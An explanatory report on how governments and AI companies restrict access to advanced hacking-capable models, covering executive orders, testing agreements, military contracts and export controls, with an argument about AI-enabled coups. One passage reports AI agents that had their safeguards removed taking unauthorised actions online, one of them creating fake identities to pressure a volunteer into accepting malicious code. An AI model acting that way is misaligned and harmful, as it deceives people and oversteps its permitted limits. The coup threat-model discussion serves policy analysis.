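# Exclusive government access to superhuman AI for weapons development and hacking, and what it does to state power

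## What exclusive access to advanced AI means and why it could give power

Exclusive access to advanced AI means that only a small group can use an AI capability or the findings it produced. The group may be the executives of one company, an intelligence agency, the staff around a head of state, or a few dozen firms that a government and a company chose together. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at breaking into software, only to selected organisations. In June President Trump ordered US agencies to design a voluntary procedure for giving the government access to such models before others. The stated purpose both times was defence. The worry is what similar arrangements would lead to if the AI were much stronger, and whether anyone outside them could tell.

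### The technology in plain terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because these models are general-purpose, a developer can produce one capable of hacking or designing viruses without setting out to do so. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated programs built for protein work at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, even though the company had not trained its models for the task. These viruses carry gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

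Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. Companies that want to keep control hold the weights on computers they manage and let customers send in requests, so they can watch what customers do and cut them off. A company can instead publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone with enough computers can run and that nobody can take back.

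Safeguards make the public version of a model refuse dangerous requests or send them elsewhere. Some safeguards are trained into the model, and others are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from answering. The unrestricted version is a copy that runs without these safeguards.

In hacking, a zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so they have had zero days to repair it. An exploit is working code or a method that uses a flaw to gain access or control. Governments collected both long before AI, and did not always keep them secret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, describes the Shadow Brokers, a group that in 2016 published a cache of hacking tools widely attributed to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. Attackers later used leaked code in WannaCry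 and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks in recent history.

### Four forms of exclusive access

The phrase covers arrangements that have rather little in common, and an argument that works for one of them can fail for another.

A group may have a model that nobody else has because it built the model and has not released it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, used more than two dozen sources to report that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. In this case the company has exclusive access, and a government gets access only if the company offers it or the law compels the company to provide it.

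A group can also have exclusive access to the unrestricted version of a model that others use in restricted form. Anthropic launched such a pair in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but on Fable, classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. More than 95% of Fable sessions never trigger the switch to the weaker model, and in those sessions Fable and Mythos perform effectively alike. In Anthropic's tests of hacking tasks, however, the safeguarded model made no progress, at least when nobody was trying to trick the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in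 cybersecurity or biomedical research can now also apply for the less restricted model.

A government can also gain an advantage by using a model before others get it, much as a grain trader would by reading the harvest report a month before other traders. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold set by the NSA. Developers who take part would give the federal government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, the organisations chosen to use a restricted model before or instead of the public. The value of this early access depends on what the government can do in that time, and the benefits can last longer than the access period. A zero-day that an agency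 finds on the second day is still useful on the fortieth, provided nobody else has found or fixed it.

Finally, a group may be the only one that knows what a model discovered, and it keeps that knowledge even if it loses access to the model. On 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They did not name the algorithms, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Soghoian's understanding, in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), is that the people who know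 the details have sworn secrecy.

Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, so it would be a mistake to conclude that somebody can now read everyone's messages. But a few people have a finding about systems that many others rely on, and those others cannot judge how serious it is. Taking a model away from its holders, or giving it to everybody, would not by itself change that.

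### Who is involved

AI companies build the models and mostly decide who uses them. Nolan observed that with Mythos Preview, a single company was in effect choosing who would have one of the most advanced hacking capabilities yet developed. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, was struck by how much depended on private actors "who aren't accountable to the public".

Their main counterparts in government are the intelligence and military agencies, in the United States chiefly the NSA and the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War). The NSA's two jobs, breaking other countries' codes and protecting American ones, can conflict because it may want both to exploit a newly found flaw and to fix it. Civilian cyber-defence agencies have only the protective job. Under the June order, America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is supposed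 to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does comparable work but belongs to GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, so the two kinds of agency are less separate there.

Legislatures fund these agencies and are meant to supervise them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists for members of the US Congress several issues the order leaves open, including the definition of a covered frontier model and funding for the new work. Allied states get what the holder chooses to share, as when Britain shared the encryption discovery. The public uses the phones, browsers and banks that contain the flaws, but has no part in the negotiations.

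### The argument in five premises

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar made the case that exclusive access could endanger a state from within in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025); Forethought is a research organisation concerned with the effects of very advanced AI. By an AI-enabled coup they mean, roughly, an illegal seizure of state power by a small group that uses AI in place of the human supporters it would otherwise need. The part of their argument that concerns exclusive access comes down to this:

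1. The AI exceeds the best human experts at tasks that decide conflicts, such as designing weapons, hacking, planning strategy and persuading people.
2. Its holders can copy it many times.
3. Few organisations can build it.
4. Its danger is a reason to restrict it.
5. Restriction leaves a few holders.

If all of that is true, a few people can do things to everyone else that the rest can neither stop nor do in return. "Superhuman capability" here means performance above that of the best human experts in a stated field, as in the opening premise. A model can be superhuman at writing exploits but mediocre at many other things.

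A state with exclusive access to an advanced AI system can run many copies of it, whereas a state that recruits the best hacker in the world has one hacker, who needs sleep and may resign or talk to a newspaper. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an expert-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. Each copy would run day and night, working about five times the hours of a human, so together they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption about computation, but even if it is a thousand times too high, the state would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 million expert hackers and engineers, more people than any intelligence agency employs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in the world's research effort at less than 5% a year, and growth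 in the total cognitive labour of AI at more than 500 times the rate for humans.

By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific reasoning. Davidson and his co-authors expected fewer companies to be building the most advanced AI over time. They cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A company whose AI could do AI research might also get far ahead of its rivals, and a government might merge the leading projects for security reasons.

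Restricting access to a superhuman hacking tool is often right because it keeps the tool from criminals, and the case for doing so gets stronger as the tool improves. But many parties with the same capability can keep each other in check, and restriction removes some of those parties. The rules that bind customers and junior staff also may not bind the person at the top. Forethought warns that a chief executive could demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity, and a head of state could do so on grounds of national security. Outsiders might not find out, since in April 2025 companies had no duty to tell the public what their internal models could do.

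Critics can dispute the claim that few organisations can build such AI. The security firm AISLE found that openly available models could also detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised for Mythos Preview. But AISLE gave those models the specific segments of code that contained the bugs, which was a large head start. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is finding the weak points in millions of lines of code and verifying that they lead to a real exploit. Even so, if skilled people with free models and good tools can do most of this, many will have the capability despite restrictions, and the argument that exclusive access gives power fails for that capability. Some security experts therefore want such models released so that every defender can use them, not just the partners a company has chosen.

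Exclusive access is one of three risk factors for AI-enabled coups that Forethought names. The other two are:

- singular loyalty, where AI that replaces soldiers and officials obeys one leader or a few;
- secret loyalty, where AI appears to serve an institution while covertly serving someone else.

Both require AI already at work inside armies or governments. Exclusive access does not, so it could matter sooner.

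### What is already observed

In 2026, companies already restrict models because their hacking abilities are dangerous, so only a limited group has access. Models can be copied like other software, although the billions of copies are a projection. Few organisations build the very best models, but it is only a forecast that everyone else will stay far enough behind for this to matter.

The evidence for superhuman performance varies by field. One security executive told Nolan that Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser within weeks. Some of the flaws were decades old. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and codebreaking uses related mathematics. In protein design, Anthropic found that Mythos 5, with the right software and no human help, matched or beat skilled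 operators. For weapons design and campaign planning, the argument still relies on abilities that AI is expected to gain. The internal models that Mills described did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, and Forethought wrote that all three risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than that of 2025. The coup scenario therefore concerns future systems, but the restricted access that would precede it already exists in a weaker form.

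### What an assessor has to find out

Someone reviewing a particular agreement needs answers to narrow questions, because knowing whether exclusive access is dangerous in general is of little help. The later questions depend on the answers to the earlier ones.

1. Who gets what? Holding the weights is different from sending requests to a company's computers, and it matters which safeguards are off and how long the others must wait.
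2. By what laws or pressure does a government keep other people from getting the same thing?
3. How much does the restricted AI add to hacking and codebreaking, compared with what skilled people can already do using public models?
4. What could it add to weapons development, where somebody still has to build and test the weapon?
5. How long does the advantage last? This involves the catch-up time, until someone outside the group has an equal capability, and the conversion time, needed to turn access to a model into a usable military or cyber capability. If conversion takes longer than catching up, the head start may be worth very little.
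6. What does the advantage allow one state to do to another?
7. What does it allow a government, or a few people inside it, to do to its own citizens?
8. What should the agreement require so that power stays divided, and who is in a position to check?
9. Which of these answers rest on evidence, and which on a guess about AI that does not exist yet?

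## What governments receive under agreements with AI companies

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that his agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not explain what access meant. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* gives three possibilities. The agency could send requests to a company-run service, run a copy inside a government system, or receive a model only to test the security of classified networks. If the agency runs its own copy, the company may no longer be able to monitor how the model is used or cut off access.

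Anyone reading such an arrangement therefore has to get past the word "access" and ask seven things.

1. Who gets access? "The government" is too vague an answer, because a codebreaking agency and an agency that protects hospitals will do different things with the same model.
2. Which version do they get? It may be the public one, a copy with fewer safeguards, or a model trained specially for hacking.
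3. How early do they get it, and before whom?
4. For what uses? Looking for flaws in order to repair them takes much the same skill as looking for flaws to exploit, so only the terms separate the two.
5. Who is left out?
6. Who can see the use? Somebody may keep logs, but logs restrain nobody unless a person with some independence reads them.
7. Who can end it, and how fast?

American agencies obtain advanced models in four main ways, and the answers differ a good deal between them.

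### Pre-release access under Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order that the White House published on 2 June 2026 deals with early access. Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well models hack, and to set the threshold for labelling one a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model gets the label after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy in the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that was excellent at designing nerve agents but poor at hacking would not get the label.

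Section 3(b) of the order makes participation voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered model. It can also give the federal government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government, partly to help secure critical infrastructure. The government's access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but the order leaves the content of those conditions to the agencies.

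Under the order's text, the 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as a preview before public release. Public release comes later, and the order doesn't limit how much later. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version with 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The White House adviser David Sacks called the cut to 30 a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

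Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, so a developer can decline to take part and still release a covered model. The order's closing provisions also rule out any legally enforceable right based on it, so a company that disagrees with its label cannot use the order as grounds to sue.

OpenAI and the government tried choosing partners jointly before the scheme existed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to roughly 20 partners whom the government had approved one by one, according to The Next Web (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI had agreed to this at the government's request, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders,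 among others. It made the model generally available on 9 July. Roytburg and Nolan also quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argued that the United States had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Under such a regime, a company that officials turn away has no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal.

### The programme from August

The agencies met their deadline for the AI framework after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Outsiders know about it only through people who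 attended the briefings.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account. A covered frontier model is now a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". This test is looser than the one in June, which considered only hacking ability, and it may or may not cover biology and weapons design. During the 30 days, the models are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from various parts of the administration review the models, and they encouraged companies to send versions as close to release as possible. It was unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether an allied government could be one.

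Employees' access to a model would also be limited during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, officials could use a new model more freely than most of the people who built it, for up to a month. The rule would also partly address a gap in earlier proposals, which left companies free to use an unreleased model internally while outsiders were still examining it.

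Open-weight models are outside the programme, and the framework states that nothing in it restricts them after release. On the day of the briefing, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference that he wanted American open models to become the world's first choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. The exclusion is odd from a safety point of view, because review before release is most useful for models whose weights can't be recalled once published. It also leaves out the strongest Chinese models, although a voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach them. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the programme depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

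Smaller American developers see both a benefit and a drawback in the exclusion of open-weight models. They avoid the paperwork, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion may not last, since Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering including open-weight models.

It is unknown how much has passed through the programme. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release in July, before the framework was in place. Later in August, Kosiba would not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational.

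### Offensive use during the 30 days

The order neither permits nor prohibits using a model on preview to attack anyone. Its statement of policy mentions hardening American systems against external threats and cultivating "America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover offence. Limits could fall under the heading "use" in section 3(b), but only the officials and companies that have seen the framework know whether it contains any.

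Section 2(d) of the order created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, in which agencies and companies coordinate their scanning, check the flaws they find and distribute patches. The order does not require agencies to send the clearinghouse the flaws they find during a preview. Under the order, the NSA could find a zero-day in a widely used browser in the first week and keep it for its own operations, although earlier, separate rules on disclosing flaws might prevent this.

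Some evidence of what agencies want to do comes from outside the preview scheme. In April, a person familiar with several intelligence agencies said that they wanted secure code and also wanted "to use AI to find network vulnerabilities", according to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*. By August, according to Defense One, the New York Times had reported that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks. The NSA was also evaluating how well the model identifies weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, which is not an attack but would be a first step towards one.

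Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, pointed out that exploiting flaws and fixing them are overlapping jobs. A flaw in an adversary's network may well exist in American systems too. Each time such a flaw is found, the NSA faces its old conflict between exploiting it and fixing it, whether or not anyone planned an attack when the preview began.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

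The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures what AI models can do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, dated 5 May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that built on earlier, renegotiated partnerships. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

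Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, because a tester who keeps getting refusals learns about the safeguards but very little about the model's abilities. A testing agreement can therefore give the government a more dangerous version of a model than a sales contract would. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators "from across government" may take part. The announcement names no agencies apart from CAISI's parent organizations, so a civilian agency's signature is weak evidence about who does the testing. The announcement also contains no rule on what evaluators may do with a flaw they find during a test.

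Some companies have gone further in public than the government has. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, along with a significant allocation of computing power. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic staff would work beside the evaluators, so the company would see at least part of the testing. Anthropic made these commitments itself, so presumably it could withdraw them.

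Giving a government a model without safeguards carries a risk even when no one intends harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards for its evaluations. Nextgov/FCW reported that the AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent created fake identities and tried to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

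### Restricted release run by the companies

In the third type, the company chooses who gets access, and this may or may not include a government agency. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations its Mythos Preview model to scan and secure their own code and open-source software. Recipients included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. The company's support was up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. On 2 June, the day of the executive order, Anthropic announced that it was adding 150 more entities in 15 countries, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

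A week later, Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 through Glasswing "in collaboration with the US government", according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The government placed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended it for everybody. The company restored access for a set of US organisations only after the government approved this on 26 June, and at the end of the month it was still coordinating with officials over its other partners, including foreign ones. By then, Anthropic needed government consent for a list of partners it had drawn up itself in April.

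Anthropic made later models more widely available. It limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to individuals and organisations that it had vetted, but the model's capabilities also power Claude Security, a product open to all its enterprise customers. Mythos 5.2, which was released in November, is also open to applications for access. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days. Anthropic says it will use the data only for safety. It would also keep an agency's traffic on the ordinary service unless the agency had negotiated different terms.

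Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI offers one version of a model widely with strong safeguards and a more permissive version to defenders it has vetted. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber under the programme in April. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. OpenAI demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington and began briefing the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). According to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*, thousands of verified developers could use the next general model, GPT-5.5, with looser cyber restrictions, while the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber went first to defenders of critical infrastructure.

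By November the programme had separate tiers. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) explains that Daybreak Blue is for finding and patching flaws, while Daybreak Red offers more advanced or non-public models for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI reports that it beats the general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. These customers therefore have a model that is better at cyber work, whereas Mythos 5 was the public model with some safeguards removed. They also face stricter identity checks, extra monitoring and more frequent check-ins between the model and OpenAI when a request is risky.

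Government cyber defenders also use Daybreak Access, and OpenAI says it has made their vulnerability research and malware analysis faster and better. An agency that gets access this way receives roughly what a bank does, and the company can monitor its use and revoke its access as with any other customer.

### Contracts for classified military networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: the AI developers OpenAI, Google, Reflection and SpaceX (which now includes xAI), the chipmaker Nvidia, and the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Microsoft. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers Impact Level 6 networks, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7 networks, a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agreements support warfighting, intelligence and the department's ordinary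 business.

The published limit on use is the phrase "for lawful operational use". It would permit hacking a foreign network or helping to design a weapon whenever American law allows the department to do those things itself, so it restrains the department least where few laws apply. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, noted in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly buys commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. Anthropic, which had wanted contractual limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, is not on the list.

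Warren complained that Congress had received no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard, even though members had asked. She requested the full contract language and asked whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms, what safeguards the department had accepted, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had yet to release a model publicly. Anyone assessing the agreements would need the same documents. It is unclear from the announcement whether the military's copies refuse fewer requests than the public's, or whether the companies can see how soldiers use them.

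It is clearer who can switch the AI off under these contracts. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it instructs agencies to prevent companies from disabling, degrading or modifying, without prior approval, any system that American forces depend on. The rule has a respectable purpose, since a supplier that objects to a war could otherwise shut down a commander's software during a battle. It also removes the supplier's strongest means of objecting. The government can still end the agreements, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes that agency heads must do so when a company's "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with administration policy.

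The same memorandum directs agencies to quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, but nothing in the fact sheet gives the military a model before other customers. These contracts mainly give the military freedom in how it uses the models, on networks that few outsiders can inspect.

### The NSA had Mythos before CISA did

By 19 April 2026, less than two weeks after Glasswing began, the NSA was using Mythos Preview, two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had briefed CISA, which does only defensive work, but the agency did not have the model. Axios' *Scoop* on CISA's position adds that CAISI was reportedly testing it by then. CISA obtained full access only around 10 June, still without clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA now has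 full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. By July it was reportedly using the model to scan government code for bugs (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*).

The NSA had Mythos Preview at least seven weeks before CISA, and longer if it started using the model before the press noticed. CISA got access to it at about the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.

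The reason for this is less certain. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traces the cuts partly to the president's resentment of the agency's former director, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Other civilian agencies were also held up. In Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, technology chiefs described a "general prohibition" on engaging further with Anthropic and near-silence from the National Cyber Director's office. Another person in the article defended that office, which had in some cases lobbied for wider access, and warned that the model was no "magical silver bullet", since an agency still has to check each reported flaw and decide what to do about it.

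The NSA could have received access first without any plan to favour attack over defence, because it also has a protective mission and had the staff and secure computers to start quickly. But the result is much the same as if someone had planned it. Where no rule sets the order of access, the agency with the most capacity and the best contacts goes first, and in the United States that agency also breaks into foreign networks. This is only one case, but it is significant because it happened under a programme whose stated purpose was defensive.

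### Patching time against a secret threshold

The main argument for early access is that it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. Attackers will eventually have tools as good as the newest model, and a month's notice could let agencies and infrastructure operators scan their own systems first. OpenAI followed a similar sequence on a smaller scale with GPT-6 Cyber. It reported the flaws the model had found in Firefox, Linux and other software, and the owners patched them before the model went to customers.

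Officials also need a way to check what a developer tells them. CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic revised them in June, and according to Anthropic, they agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. A government without such access would have to rely on what the company or its competitors said. Cairncross prefers flexible arrangements like this to regulation, which he thinks would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it got through the process.

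Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects to the label. In a post that Breaking Defense quotes, he wrote that the NSA awards it through a classified test that a developer "can't see or contest", and that companies can decline the program but not the label. The order attaches no penalty to the label, so any harm would come from how others use it. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that refusing to take part could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation, which may make participation nearly mandatory in practice.

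Keeping the test questions secret is defensible. If the NSA published them, a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold, and foreign services could study what the agency considers dangerous. It is much harder to see why the permitted uses, the participating agencies and the rules for choosing partners must also be secret. Twenty-eight organisations, as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, asked Trump in September to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories accept that the government may have to withhold some portions, but they want to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also point out that whoever sees the most powerful models first has some power to deny them to the public. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill on the subject,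 wants to move the work to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

Early government access helps get flaws patched only if they are reported to people who can patch them. If the NSA alone has the model for a month and has no duty to share its findings, a rural hospital gains little. The hospital could benefit a lot if CISA and the clearinghouse were involved from the first day. The order as it stands allows either arrangement.

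### The four types compared

| | Pre-release access under Order 14409 | CAISI testing agreements | Restricted release run by companies | Classified-network contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access? | Federal officials from several agencies, then partners whom the company and the government choose together | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Organisations that Anthropic or OpenAI vets, including some agencies; officials have sometimes had to approve the list | Defense Department users of secret and more highly classified networks |
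| Which version? | A closed model close to release; state of its safeguards undisclosed | Often a copy with reduced or no safeguards | A copy with fewer safeguards, or a model trained for cyber work | Undisclosed |
| How early? | Up to 30 days before the trusted partners | Before public release, with no published time limit; some models never reach the public | Before the public, or instead of it | No known head start, but agencies have orders to adopt new models rapidly |
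| For what uses? | Terms unpublished; the order neither permits nor forbids offensive use | Measuring abilities and safeguards; rules on using the findings undisclosed | Finding and fixing flaws, and attacking systems with the owner's permission | Any "lawful operational use" |
| Who is left out? | The public, developers of open-weight models, and perhaps allied governments | The public and most outside researchers | Everyone whom the company has not vetted; at first, CISA | Anthropic as a supplier; the public |
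| Who can see the use? | Detailed logs exist; who reads them is undisclosed | CAISI, and in Anthropic's case company staff working alongside | The company | The department; the companies' view is undisclosed, and Congress lacks the terms |
| Who can end it? | A developer can decline to join; a president can revoke the order | Terms undisclosed | The company, or the government by legal order | The government; a company needs approval before it disables a system in use |

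## How governments restrict other people's access by law and pressure

Developers can decline to join the early-access scheme under Executive Order 14409. In July 2026 Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replied that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict who gets a model. He said companies tempted to stay outside the scheme now know about these tools (S&P Global, 2026).

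BIS, which administers export controls, had used one of those tools on Anthropic a month earlier. A developer deciding whether to share a model early would normally weigh the trouble of sharing against the goodwill it earns. If officials can also take the model off the market, the developer has to consider that risk too, and it may accept terms it would otherwise refuse, even if nobody makes a threat. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved partners, though the timing alone doesn't show that the letter was the reason.

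### The first letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. With immediate effect, it required the company to have a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

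The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell who was American. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that customers register with an email address and are not asked their nationality. Checking customers' locations would not have solved the problem, because software can disguise a location and a Canadian on a temporary visa in San Francisco is still a foreign national. Even a perfect nationality check would have left a large gap, since any American could have passed the models' answers to a foreigner. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours. Reddie (2026) acknowledges in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

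Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. Export rules normally work through published lists of goods, destinations and customers, but this kind of letter lets BIS tell a single company in private that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. No interagency review took place in this case.

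The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for applying that ground to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

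### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department treated a foreign national's use of Fable as an export, even though users only exchange text with a computer run by Anthropic and never receive the model's weights. This applied inside the United States too, so a Canadian using Fable in Chicago counted as an export to Canada. For such cases Commerce relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule makes obvious sense for blueprints, but it is much less clear that a person who reads a model's answer has received the model.

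*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, makes the fullest case against Commerce. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. BIS also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on those opinions and that they remain on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. That suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power, although legislatures sometimes pass laws just to settle a doubt.

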